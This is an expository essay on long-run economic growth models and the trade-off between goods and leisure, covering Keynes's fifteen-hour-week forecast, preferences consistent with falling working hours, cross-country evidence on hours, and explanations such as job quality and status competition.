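# Wealth, leisure and human capacity in models of long-run economic growth

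## What growth models count, and what people give up for it

Economic growth is a lasting rise in the goods and services an economy produces, usually expressed per person. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2016) puts it at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, adjusted for inflation. A growth model is a small set of equations that reproduces such a path from what the economy has to work with, how much of its output people save, and how they divide their time.

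Output figures don't count free time. CORE Econ, a free online economics textbook, points out that South Korea and France have similar incomes per person, although French workers have much more free time. Poland and the United States have similar free time but very different incomes. When an hour of work produces more than it used to, people can take the gain as more goods or shorter hours, or they can spend the spare hours learning something that will make their later work more productive. Most of the theory follows from the fact that an hour spent on one of these uses is unavailable for the others.

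### Output and its inputs

The standard starting point is a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output:

Y = F(K, A·h·L)

Y is a year's output. K is produced capital, meaning things made to help produce other things, such as machines, buildings, software and computers. L is total hours of paid work. h is human capital per hour, meaning the skill, knowledge and health that make an hour of work more productive. A is technology, which in practice covers the stock of useful ideas and anything else that lets the same inputs yield more. If A or h doubles, forty hours of work produce as much as eighty did before, with the same capital.

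Economists usually assume that doubling K and L together doubles output, since a second factory with a second crew should make as much as the first. Doubling the machines alone does less, because the same crew has to run them all. A common formula with both properties is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = K^α · (A·h·L)^(1−α)

In competitive markets, α equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Jones reports that this share averaged 34.2% in the United States between 1948 and 2000 and reached 38.7% by 2012, so one third is a reasonable approximation. With α at one third, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%.

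K can nevertheless grow without limit. Each year people consume part of output and invest the rest, and next year's stock is this year's stock plus the investment, less what has worn out. A bigger economy can therefore invest more. Hours of work don't accumulate this way. More people can supply more hours in total, but they also have to share the output, and no one's day gets longer than 24 hours. Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that "capital accumulates with output whereas labor does not". Jones similarly calls time "the one thing that technological progress cannot create".

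Since machines alone run into diminishing returns, something else has to drive long-run growth. Rearranging the Cobb–Douglas formula shows what it can be:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) · h · A

The left side is productivity, or output per hour of work. It can rise because the economy has more capital per unit of output, because workers are more skilled, or because technology improves. Jones applies this split to American private business from 1948 to 2013, when output per hour grew by 2.5% a year. Capital per unit of output contributed 0.1 percentage points, changes in the workforce (chiefly more schooling) contributed 0.3, and technology (A) contributed 2.0, or 80% of the total. The parts add up to slightly less than 2.5 because of rounding. The technology figure is a residual, so it includes any growth that the measured inputs cannot account for.

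The same formula gives the output people give up when they work less. If everyone halves their hours overnight, output first falls by 37% rather than 50%, because each remaining hour has twice the machinery behind it. But if people go on saving the same share of a smaller output, they can no longer replace all the machines that wear out. The capital stock gradually falls relative to its old path until output is also half of what it would have been. From then on the economy grows as fast as before, from a lower level, provided that A and h keep improving at their old pace. They may not, since research and study also take hours.

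### The daily budget

Output matters only for what people do with it, so growth models add a utility function, U(C, leisure), which rises with consumption C and with leisure. An extra unit of either adds less utility the more of it a person already has. In the simplest models, leisure means all time outside paid work, including time spent doing laundry; more detailed accounts exclude housework, study and personal care.

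CORE Econ's *Hours of work and technological progress* illustrates the choice between income and free time with the example of Karim, who is moving to Madrid and expects to earn €30 an hour. At that wage he would work seven hours a day, which would leave him 17 hours free and €210 to spend. When he arrives, he finds that jobs pay €45 an hour. He could now earn €315 by working seven hours, or €210 by working four hours and 40 minutes. He chooses to work six hours and 40 minutes and earn €300.

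Karim's higher wage affects his working hours in two ways. A free hour used to cost him €30 of goods and now costs €45, which gives him a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. The higher wage also makes him richer, and richer people want more of the things they value, including free time. This income effect gives him a reason to work less. For Karim the income effect is larger, so he works twenty minutes less a day, but that result depends on the tastes the textbook assumes, and with other tastes he would have worked longer.

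History has examples of both. According to CORE Econ's *Explaining our working hours*, the average British worker worked 266 days in 1600 and 318 in 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had begun to raise wages. During the twentieth century, wages rose and working time fell. CORE Econ's explanation is that people who had little to consume were keen to spend extra pay on goods, while their better-off descendants valued free time more relative to goods. This is an interpretation, since nobody can observe preferences directly, and the simple model leaves out culture and politics.

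Which of the two effects is larger depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. Suppose a worker lives on wages alone, and his enjoyment of free time does not depend on how much he consumes. When his wage rises by 1%, each hour of work buys 1% more goods, and he consumes 1% more if he keeps the same hours. If an extra unit of consumption is then worth 1% less to him, the two changes cancel and he has no reason to change his hours. If it is worth 2% less, an hour's pay brings him less satisfaction than before, so he works less. If it is worth only 0.5% less, he works more.

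So theory alone does not predict that richer people work less. The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in a chapter that Econlib quotes, note that Lionel Robbins published an article in 1930 showing these conflicting effects. A far more famous essay from the same year took one of them for granted.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes asked how people would live in a hundred years. He first presented the argument in talks to small societies in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during the slump. He thought the pessimism around him was mistaken about the long run. He argued that ordinary living standards had hardly changed for some four thousand years before 1700, because people made few important inventions and failed to accumulate capital, and that invention and capital then both began to compound.

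Keynes's favourite illustration was the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it in 1580. By his reckoning, at 3¼% compound interest, this would have grown to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held in foreign investments in 1930. He supposed that the world's capital might grow by 2% a year, and judged that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1%. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century, provided there were no important wars or increases in population. Bibow (2023), in *In the long run we still can possibly all “live wisely…”*, observes that before growth theory properly existed, Keynes had picked out the factors it would treat as the main drivers of growth.

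Keynes based his argument about working hours on a division of human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation, while satisfying relative needs makes them feel superior to others. He allowed that relative needs might be insatiable, since the general level keeps rising. But he thought absolute needs could be met, and that people would then prefer to give their energies to "non-economic purposes". In the terms used earlier, he expected the income effect to be much larger than the substitution effect.

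Keynes based the fifteen-hour week on his view that most people would be unhappy with no work at all and that three hours a day would satisfy them, not on a calculation of the labour that the economy of 2030 would require. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) reads the essay as saying that people could by then meet their consumption needs with very little work or none. Keynes was worried about the leisure. He expected technological unemployment, in which people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, to be temporary, but he looked on the loss of old habits of work "with dread".

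By Crafts's figures, a fifteen-hour week would have given British men about 50% more time for leisure and housework than they had in 1931. They worked 48.1 hours a week that year, which left 63.9 hours after eight hours of sleep a night. Working fifteen hours would have left 97.

### A century at 2% a year

Keynes gave a range for goods and a figure for hours but did not show that the two were consistent. If productivity grows by 2% a year, it rises 7.2-fold in a hundred years (1.02^100 ≈ 7.24). Keynes's own figure for capital growing at that rate was seven and a half, probably because he rounded twenty years' growth up to a half and compounded from there. If people start from a 40-hour week, the same share of them have jobs, and output per hour does not depend on how many hours they work, then after a century today's quantity of goods takes about 5.5 hours of work a week, twice that quantity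 takes about 11, and 7.2 times that quantity takes the full 40.

| What people choose after a century | Goods, as a multiple of today's | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only more goods | 7.2 | 40 |
| Only more leisure | 1 | 5.5 |
| An even proportional split | 2.7 | 15 |
| Keynes's lower figure for living standards | 4 | 22 |
| Keynes's upper figure for living standards | 8 | 44 |

In the even split, people multiply their goods by 2.7 and divide their hours by the same number, or about 1% more goods and 1% less work each year. That gives them a fifteen-hour week but less than the fourfold rise in living standards. At 2% a year, the eightfold rise would require people to work longer than they do now.

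Having both more goods and more leisure requires faster productivity growth. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts the American full-time week at 47 hours in 1930. Reaching a 15-hour week with four times the goods over a century takes a 12.5-fold rise in output per hour, or 2.6% a year. With eight times the goods, it takes a 25-fold rise, or 3.3% a year. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, or roughly 2.35% a year. Over a full century, that rate would yield a tenfold gain, enough for four times the goods in a week of about 18 hours, which is close to the modest end of Keynes's forecast.

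People have mostly taken the gains from growth as goods rather than leisure. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026) reports that American output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, while Friedman finds that the average working week was still 38.5 hours in 2012. In Britain, Crafts finds that output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, and that men's yearly hours had fallen by more than a quarter. Keynes was right about wealth, at least on average, but far off about the working week. Perhaps he underrated his own second class of needs, those we feel only when satisfying them makes us feel superior to others.

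### Output without hours

In every row of that table, people who want more free time have to give up goods. The reason lies in the production function. Put L at zero in the Cobb–Douglas formula and output is zero, however many machines the economy owns. Trammell and Korinek set beside it the extreme case in which machines can replace workers completely:

Y = a·K + b·L

Suppose output is a·K + b·L, where a is what each unit of capital K produces and b is what each hour of work L produces. If no one works, output is still a·K, and it keeps growing as long as machines build new machines faster than the old ones wear out. Taking an hour off still reduces output by b, but b·L becomes a smaller share of output as capital grows.

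Economists now use models of this kind to think about AGI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or compute. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI in which growth comes from expanding compute and labour's share of national income tends to zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) adds a third input to K and L, called artificial labour. It does workers' tasks, but investors can own it and build more of it, as they can with machines. Growth would then no longer be held back by the fact that capital can accumulate while hours of work cannot.

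These prospects have revived Keynes's forecast. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, disputes predictions by the banker Jamie Dimon and by Bill Gates that AI could bring a working week of two or three days. If output hardly needs human hours, more free time slows growth very little. But most people get their share of output through wages, and a model in which L hardly matters to production still leaves open how they would be paid. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Both cut total hours by two fifths, but with 40% unemployment, two workers in five get all the new free time and no wage, while a three-day week gives everyone two more days off.

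## How rising productivity is divided between goods and leisure

After a century of productivity growth at 2% a year, people could have 7.2 times today's goods, today's goods with a 5.5-hour working week, or some of each. Their choice depends on their utility function. For decades, the standard utility function in growth economics ruled out any lasting change in working hours, however rich people became. But hours worked per person in today's rich countries fell by nearly half between 1870 and 1998, so some economists have looked for a function that lets hours fall while the rest of the economy grows steadily.

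### One worker's choice

Take a worker who lives on wages alone. He works h hours at a wage w and spends everything he earns, so his consumption is c = w·h. A common way to write his utility, which the economist Thomas MaCurdy proposed in 1981, is

u = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψ·h^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ)

The first part is what he gets from goods. The curvature of utility is σ, which means that when his consumption rises by 1%, an extra unit becomes σ% less valuable to him. At σ = 1 this part would divide by zero, so the logarithm of c replaces it. The second part is the burden of work, scaled by ψ. The labour elasticity is θ, which means that if his wage rose by 1% too briefly to make him richer, he would work θ% more during that time. When θ is low, the burden of an extra hour grows quickly as his working week gets longer.

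He keeps adding hours as long as the pay is worth more to him than the effort. One more hour buys w goods, each worth c^(−σ) to him, and costs him ψ·h^(1/θ), so he stops where

w·c^(−σ) = ψ·h^(1/θ)

Since c = w·h, this becomes

w^(1−σ)·h^(−σ) = ψ·h^(1/θ)

and collecting the hours on one side gives

h^(σ+1/θ) = w^(1−σ)/ψ

Hours are therefore proportional to w^(−ν), where ν = (σ−1)/(σ+1/θ). If σ is 1, ν is zero and he works the same hours at any wage. If σ is above 1, ν is positive and he works less as his wage rises. With σ = 1.75 and θ = 0.5, ν is 0.75/3.75, or 0.2.

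Suppose he works 40 hours a week and his wage doubles. If he kept to 40 hours he would have twice the goods, but an extra unit would be worth only 30% as much to him as before, so an hour's pay would bring him about 40% less satisfaction. He therefore cuts back. As he does so, goods become a little scarcer and the last hour of the week less tiring, until pay and effort balance again at 34.8 hours. He ends up with 74% more goods and 13% less work. Other values of σ give other results:

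| σ (with θ = 0.5) | ν | Weekly hours after the wage doubles | Goods, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 45.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 0.2 | 34.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 28.3 | 1.4 |

Measured in growth rates, ν is the share of a wage rise that people take as leisure. An even split between goods and leisure, which would produce Keynes's fifteen-hour week within a century, requires ν = 0.5 and therefore σ = 4. If ν were 1, people would want a fixed quantity of goods and would use every wage rise to work less, which is roughly what Keynes expected once they had met their absolute needs. Hours alone cannot determine σ, because other combinations of σ and θ, such as σ = 1.5 and θ = 1, also give ν = 0.2.

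### Preferences that fit steady growth

Over long periods, American output and consumption per person have grown at a steady rate, while the ratio of capital to output has changed little. Economists call this balanced growth, and they want the households in their models to choose it. In 1988 Robert King, Charles Plosser and Sergio Rebelo described the utility functions that lead households to choose balanced growth while working constant hours. Utility has to depend on consumption c and hours worked h through the product c·v(h), where v(h) falls as h rises.

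Hours stay constant because, with utility of this kind, the amount of goods a person requires for one more hour of work is proportional to what that person already consumes. When wages and consumption both double, an extra hour earns twice as much, but the person also requires twice as much to work it. The income and substitution effects therefore cancel exactly. In MaCurdy's function, where goods and effort enter separately, they cancel only if σ is 1.

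Macroeconomists widely adopted the King–Plosser–Rebelo preferences, largely because American hours per person have shown no trend since the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the postwar American record is an exception and a poor basis for generalising. They look for preferences under which hours fall at a constant rate while output, consumption and capital grow at constant rates. They keep the usual assumptions that tastes do not change, that lifetime utility is a sum over the years, and that people discount the future at a constant rate.

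Let productivity grow by a factor γ each year, so that γ = 1.02 means 2% growth. If hours change by a factor γ^(−ν), pay changes by γ·γ^(−ν), which is γ^(1−ν). Consumption has to grow at that same rate to stay in line with income. Boppart and Krusell prove that people choose this path at every wage level only if their utility depends on

c·v(h·c^(ν/(1−ν)))

Setting ν to zero gives the King–Plosser–Rebelo preferences. When ν is positive, consumption also appears inside v, so the same working week is more burdensome for a richer person. As consumption grows, hours fall just fast enough to keep h·c^(ν/(1−ν)) constant. MaCurdy's function belongs to this wider class, so the worker in the example above is on a balanced growth path if his wage grows steadily. This also holds if he has savings, as long as his income from capital grows at the same rate as his earnings from work.

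In this model the taste for leisure permanently affects economic growth. Output per person grows by a factor of γ^(1−ν) a year, more slowly than productivity whenever ν is positive. Boppart and Krusell conclude that economists should stop assuming a fixed labour supply in growth models, and that falling working hours do not indicate a malfunctioning economy.

### The long decline in hours

Boppart and Krusell draw their main evidence from 25 countries in Europe, the Americas and elsewhere between 1870 and 1998. Hours per person fell by about 0.46% a year, a rate that would halve them in 150 years. The earliest figures are weak because only Britain's were measured directly and the others are extrapolations. But the decline since 1950, which does not depend on those figures, is nearly as fast.

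| Measure of hours | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Per person, 25 countries | 1870–1998 | −0.46% |
| Per person, the same countries | 1950–1998 | −0.40% |
| Per person aged 14 and over, United States | 1900–2005 | −0.29% |
| Per person aged 15–64, United States | 1950–2013 | no clear trend |
| Per worker outside farming, United States | 1830–2015 | −0.32% |
| Per worker outside farming, United States | 1970–2015 | −0.21% |

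The post-war United States stands out because hours worked per person stayed roughly flat. The average worker's week kept getting shorter, but a much larger share of people took paid jobs, mainly because women entered the labour force. Canada's hours were similarly flat, while those of Germany and France fell unusually fast. Women's participation can't rise for ever, so Boppart and Krusell expect American hours per person to start falling again if productivity keeps growing.

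Boppart and Krusell estimate ν from these trends. If productivity grows by about 2% a year and hours fall by about 0.4%, then 0.996 = 1.02^(−ν), and ν is about 0.2. They chose ν to fit the decline in hours, so the formula summarizes the past. Some independent support comes from the economists Jonathan Heathcote, Kjetil Storesletten and Giovanni Violante, who in 2014 estimated a MaCurdy function from data on individual consumers. Boppart and Krusell calculate that those estimates imply a ν of 0.184.

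*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly lower number from a longer and wider record, covering the whole world from 1800 to 2025. Yearly hours per worker fell from about 3,200 to 2,100, and when productivity was 1% higher, hours were about 0.15% lower. The paper also reports that people used 35–40% of the productivity gain for extra leisure. That share is based on levels of output. Productivity rose 24-fold and output per person 15-fold, so output per person is about 38% smaller than it would have been with unchanged hours. Measured in growth rates, leisure took about 15% of the same gain.

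The decline in working hours was far from even. By the same method, Andreescu and colleagues find that 41% of the productivity gain went to leisure between 1860 and 1980, but minus 8% between 1980 and 2025, when hours worked per person rose slightly.

### Fifteen hours at the historical rate

With productivity growing by 2% a year and a ν of 0.2, hours fall by 0.4% a year and consumption grows by 1.6%. After a century, people who started with a 40-hour week work 27 hours and have 4.9 times the goods. The increase in goods is within Keynes's range for living standards, but the working week is still well above his fifteen hours, which it reaches after about 245 years.

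Faster growth would bring that date closer. If wages grew by 10% a year, hours would fall by 1.9% a year, and a 40-hour week would shrink to 15 hours in about 51 years. Wages would still have to rise by the same amount. If hours vary with the wage to the power of −0.2, cutting them from 40 to 15 requires a wage (40/15)^5, or about 135, times as high. People would then consume around 50 times as much as at the start. No country has experienced such a large rise, so nobody knows whether ν would stay constant.

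The calculation also assumes that wages rise with productivity. If the gains went to the owners of capital instead, output per hour could grow by 10% a year while the pay of a worker who owned no capital stayed the same, and under this formula he would have no reason to shorten his week.

### Workers who cannot afford time off

The formula cannot hold at very low wages either. It gives longer hours as wages fall, until the hours exceed the time workers have. *Endogenous Working Hours, Overlapping Generations, and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (Irmen, 2023) builds this limit into a model in which people have preferences in Boppart and Krusell's class, work and save when young, and live on their savings when old.

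In Irmen's model, workers paid less than a critical wage work all their available hours, and a rise in pay changes only what they buy and save. Above that wage, they work a fraction of those hours equal to (critical wage/actual wage)^ν. If ν were 0.2, someone earning twice the critical wage would take 13% of their available hours as leisure, and someone earning 32 times as much as the critical wage would take half. Irmen uses a higher ν of 0.288, based on assumed wage growth of 2% a year and a 0.57% annual fall in hours per worker in a group of industrialised countries between 1870 and 2000.

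Irmen interprets the critical wage as the point at which people have adequately met their basic needs, but the equations contain no minimum quantity of food or housing. The critical wage also depends partly on how unpleasant work is, and people start taking time off at a lower wage when the work is worse.

Other economists do include a minimum in the utility function, by counting only consumption above a subsistence level. The curvature of utility is then c/(c − subsistence), which is 2 for someone who consumes twice the subsistence level and 1.1 for someone who consumes ten times the subsistence level. With θ still at 0.5, this lowers ν from 0.25 to below 0.04. Hours worked therefore fall as people escape poverty and then level off, whereas under Boppart and Krusell's preferences they fall at a constant rate indefinitely.

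The evidence does not settle which is right. In Boppart and Krusell's 25 countries, hours worked fell almost as fast after 1950 as before, which fits a constant ν. But Andreescu and colleagues find that hours per worker have become less responsive to productivity. Comparing each country with its own past, they estimate that 1% more productivity went with 0.18% fewer hours over the whole period since 1800, but only 0.08% fewer since 1980. They suggest that weaker trade unions may explain this, and that an extra free hour may matter less to people who already have weekends and paid holidays.

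### Rich and poor countries today

If people work less as they get richer, adults in poor countries should now work the longest hours. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2017) found that they work substantially more than adults in rich countries, and that this holds for both men and women and at all ages. However, *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026), which uses more recent data from 160 countries, finds that hours are highest in the middle of the income range. NBER's summary of these data, *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), gives 23 hours a week per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income countries.

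The rise in hours at the lower end does not fit Irmen's model, in which the poorest people work the most. The kind of work people do partly explains the rise. According to the NBER summary, farm workers put in about 40 hours a week at every level of development, while workers in manufacturing and market services in middle-income countries average around 50. Hours therefore rise when people move from farms to factories and shops, regardless of how much they value leisure.

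Gethin and Saez make a stronger claim, that average hours among adults aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, hardly vary with development. In the United States, the average was about 30 hours a week in 1900 and still is, because men's hours fell and women's paid hours rose by a similar amount. Yet Boppart and Krusell's American series, which covers everyone aged 14 and over, fell by about a quarter between 1900 and 2005. Together, these figures imply that most of the decline came from teenagers and older people, who now spend more time in school and retirement.

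Gethin and Saez attribute this pattern to public policy, because national income no longer predicts how much the young and the old work once they account for school attendance and pension coverage. Income may still matter, however. Countries can afford long schooling and public pensions largely because they are rich, so holding both constant removes one of the main ways in which income could reduce work. The finding also shows that people have taken much of their free time as whole years at the end of life, which the simple model of a weekly choice between pay and rest leaves out.

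Hours of paid work also miss a change inside the home. Andreescu and colleagues used time diaries from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to compare weekly hours among people aged 15 to 64:

| Weekly hours | Women, 1960–80 | Women, 2000–25 | Men, 1960–80 | Men, 2000–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that counts towards national output | 16.5 | 23.1 | 35.4 | 29.2 |
| Housework and care | 38.9 | 28.9 | 14.2 | 16.9 |
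| Total | 55.4 | 52.0 | 49.6 | 46.1 |

Average paid hours across men and women (top row) barely changed, but total work fell by about three and a half hours a week for each sex. Women did less housework and more paid work, while men did the reverse, and for both the decrease was larger than the increase. Leisure can therefore grow even when average paid hours stay flat. The surveys don't cover exactly the same countries in each period, so small differences mean little.

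### Who sets the hours

The derivation above assumes that the worker picks his own hours, but few employees can. Andreescu and colleagues argue that the elasticity of hours with respect to productivity is mainly "political". Hours fell fastest between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were gaining strength, and they fell further in Europe, where those movements began, than in the United States. During early industrialisation, British hours rose while average height declined, which suggests that people were not working longer to enjoy more goods.

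Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Gethin and Saez find that people in high-tax countries work less, but the direct effect of taxes disappears once they account for labour regulation and the spread of formal employment. According to the NBER summary, people in countries with the strictest workplace rules work about 20% fewer hours than people in countries with none. These are correlations, and voters who want more free time may elect governments that pass stricter rules.

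Boppart and Krusell similarly argue that, over a century or more, institutions must themselves respond to what people want, and that a decline this steady across so many countries calls for a deeper explanation than any one country's laws. Andreescu and colleagues report that the hours of the self-employed, which no employer sets, tend to move in the same direction as those of employees. They take this as evidence of social norms, but it fits a growing preference for leisure just as well.

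The two accounts are partly compatible, because a campaign for the eight-hour day needs workers who would rather have time than extra pay, and those workers may not get shorter hours without a campaign. But if ν reflects preferences alone, another doubling of wages should cut hours by about 13%. If it also depends on workers' bargaining power, the same doubling could leave hours unchanged.

### Different households, and the decision to stop

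The model's single household represents everyone, and it would be misleading to read its behaviour as a prediction about individuals. Applied to individuals, a positive ν would mean that people with permanently high wages work less than people with low ones. Many economists believe that they work more, although Bick and colleagues find that in most countries workers with higher wages work fewer hours. Boppart and Krusell point out that highly educated people work longer weeks but also start their careers later, so comparing hours over whole lifetimes might give a different result. People who find effort less burdensome may also work more and earn more per hour as a result. High wages and long hours would then go together even if a raise led each person to work less.

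A model with a single household also cannot show what happens when growth is unequal. If average productivity rises but most people's wages do not, the theory predicts that most people's hours will stay constant. Boppart and Krusell mention this as one possible reason why American working hours have been flat in recent decades.

Working hours in the formula also never reach zero. Each halving of hours requires a 32-fold rise in wages, and going from 40 hours a week to one requires a rise of about 100 million times. This is because the model assumes that people live on wages alone, so they would have nothing to consume if they stopped working, and because the first few minutes of work in MaCurdy's function take almost no effort. Real jobs usually require a minimum number of hours, and real people have savings, pensions or partners with an income, so many go from full-time work straight to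 none.

In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) model households that differ in age, sex, wealth, productivity, parenthood and dislike of work. Each person either works at least a minimum number of hours or doesn't work at all. With a σ of 1.7 and a θ of 0.5, the model reproduces the main trends in American men's and women's hours since 1960 fairly well. But they have to assume that the burden of working was about five and a half times as large for women in the 1960s as in 2008, and they don't explain why it fell.

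In this model, everyone eventually stops working, and people who are rich, unproductive or especially averse to work stop sooner. When Boppart and colleagues simulate it with steady productivity growth and no further fall in the cost of work for women, hours worked per person decline, and mothers of young children are the first to leave paid work.

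## Why working hours have fallen so slowly

A ν of 0.2 describes how slowly working hours fall as wages rise, but it doesn't explain why. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* (Epstein and Kimball, 2021) compares the United States with 16 other rich countries between 1960 and 2019. Consumption per person more than tripled, while hours per person rose by 13% in the United States and fell by an average of 15% in the other countries. In MaCurdy's function, with a curvature of 2 and a labour elasticity of 0.5, tripling consumption would have cut hours by 31%.

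The slow fall in working hours would not be a puzzle if the curvature of utility were close to 1, as many growth models assume. Epstein and Kimball think it is higher, because most estimates of how people shift their spending between years imply a higher value. They also reject the idea that people hardly adjust their hours to anything, since people with more unearned income choose to earn noticeably less. If they are right, something has made the last hour of work worthwhile even for people who already have plenty. Perhaps work has become less of a burden, or extra goods have kept more of their value than standard utility functions allow.

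### Pleasanter work

MaCurdy's function makes an hour of work equally burdensome in a coal mine and an office. Epstein and Kimball let jobs differ, and write the benefit of an hour's work as

B = λ·w + J

Here w is the hourly wage and λ is the value of an extra unit of consumption, so λ·w is the satisfaction that an hour's pay brings. J is job utility, the satisfaction an hour of work brings apart from the pay. It is positive if someone would do at least a little of the job unpaid, and negative if they would not. People add hours of work until giving up another hour of free time would lose them as much satisfaction as B.

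Suppose an hour's pay brings a worker 10 units of satisfaction and the job itself takes away 2, so J is −2 and B is 8. His wage and consumption then double. With a curvature of 2, each unit of goods is worth a quarter as much to him as before, so his doubled hourly pay brings him only 5 units of satisfaction. He will keep the same hours if B is still 8, which requires J to rise from −2 to 3. He would then have to enjoy the job enough to do a little of it unpaid, which he would never have done before.

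Employers have a reason to make work more pleasant. As workers get richer, an extra euro of pay means less to them, so money becomes a less effective way to attract staff. In the model, firms spend on air conditioning, parking or a gym until the last euro adds as much satisfaction as a euro of pay would, and they spend more as λ falls. Some improvements cost little, such as letting people choose when they work or training managers to criticise without shouting. But effort is productive, so firms also demand more of it, to the point where the last bit should be unpleasant even in a job that people like.

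If better jobs have kept hours steady, economic growth has raised welfare by more than the growth in consumption. When hours are constant, and consumption and earnings grow at the same rate, the improvement in jobs is worth σ − 1 times the growth in consumption. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in consumption comes with a 2% gain in welfare, half of it from better jobs. The value of better jobs is measured in money, as roughly the amount workers would have to receive to accept the old conditions. Epstein and Kimball infer this value from the hours people work, not from direct measurements of jobs, and they accept that other explanations for steady hours would change the estimate.

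Direct evidence on whether work has become more pleasant is mixed. In *The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work*, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl (2018) used an American survey from 2010, 2012 and 2013 in which people rated their feelings during particular activities from 0 to 6. They averaged the ratings for work within 12 broad groups of occupations, then calculated what the national average would have been given the mix of occupations in earlier years. Since 1950, the move out of farming and factory work has made jobs less painful and less tiring but more stressful. Women have moved into work that they find happier and more meaningful, while men have moved into work that they find less so. None of the averages for the whole workforce changed by more than about 0.2 points.

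Women's paid hours rose over this period and men's fell, as the theory predicts, but women also entered occupations in which they had once faced high barriers. A bigger problem is that Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl assume each occupation felt the same in 1950 as it does now. Their method therefore misses air conditioning and better managers, the kind of improvement Epstein and Kimball have in mind. In *Job quality*, Kenworthy uses survey questions that American employees have answered since the late 1980s or early 2000s. Most of the twelve poor working conditions covered have become neither more nor less common. Three have spread, including having too much work, which about a third of employees report. Pleasanter jobs are therefore a doubtful explanation for America's flat hours in recent decades, though they may have mattered more before.

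Pay differences between jobs could provide a sharper test. If two jobs stay the same while the economy grows, the extra pay that persuades people to take the less pleasant one should grow by σ% for every 1% rise in consumption. If σ is 2, this premium would quadruple when consumption doubled. Epstein and Kimball suggest using such premiums to measure σ, the curvature of utility.

In the very long run, MaCurdy's function implies that hours shrink towards zero as wages rise. Under Epstein and Kimball's equation, people keep working even if λ·w falls to zero, as long as J is positive, because they like their jobs at least as much as whatever else they would do with the time.

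### Keeping up with richer people

Keynes's second class of needs offers another possible explanation. Some things, such as a house in the best district or a place at the most selective school, are valuable because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, and Robert Frank has compared the competition for them to an arms race. Each person can rise in the ranking by working and spending more, but if everyone does so, the ranking stays the same and everyone has less free time.

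A small change to MaCurdy's function shows how comparison with others could slow the fall in hours. A worker's consumption c is replaced with c/r^a, where r is the average consumption of the people he compares himself with and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on the comparison. If everyone's consumption grows together, he chooses his hours as though the curvature of utility were a + (1−a)·σ. At a = 1 he cares only about his relative position, this effective curvature is 1, and his hours never fall. Keynes's fifteen-hour week within a century required σ = 4. With σ = 4 and a = 0.75, the effective curvature is 1.75, which gives the observed ν of 0.2. People could therefore have had the taste for leisure that Keynes expected and still have cut their hours slowly. But the weight of 0.75 is only an illustration, and a plain curvature of 1.75 with no comparison would fit the hours data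 equally well.

Other versions of the theory are easier to test. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, build on Thorstein Veblen, who argued at the end of the nineteenth century that people copy the spending of those richer than themselves. In their model a person gets satisfaction from c − v·r, where r is now the consumption of a richer group and v is the strength of the comparison. With logarithmic utility and a constant burden per hour, his working time is

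hours = hours without the comparison + v·r/w

A worker would work 40 hours a week if he ignored everyone else. The richer group also works 40 hours but earns twice his wage, so its consumption equals 80 hours of his pay. If v is 0.1, comparing himself with that group makes him feel poorer by eight hours' pay, so he works 48 hours. He then feels as though he had 40 hours' pay, as he would without the comparison, but he has eight fewer hours of free time. If all wages double, he still works 48 hours. If the richer group's wage rises by half and his stays the same, he works 52.

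This model therefore predicts longer hours where the rich are further ahead. Bowles and Park tested this prediction on ten countries between 1963 and 1998, measuring inequality as the ratio of high earnings (the 90th percentile) to median earnings. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, changes common to all countries in a given year, wages, output per person, unemployment, union membership and women's share of employment. Increases in inequality of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, were associated with 3.4% longer hours. Taken literally, their estimate accounts for 59% of the difference in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. *Rising Income Inequality and Longer Work Hours* (2025) reports a similar pattern in many more countries from 1960 to 2019. A one-tenth increase in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, predicted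 60 more hours of work a year.

Inequality could lengthen working hours even without envy. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that more unequal pay makes a promotion worth more, so people work longer to get one. Bowles and Park concede that both envy and this incentive probably operate. But they also find longer hours where average pay differs more between industries, a gap that workers cannot close by staying late to impress their boss. They did not find a source of variation in inequality that was clearly independent of hours, so the direction of cause remains uncertain.

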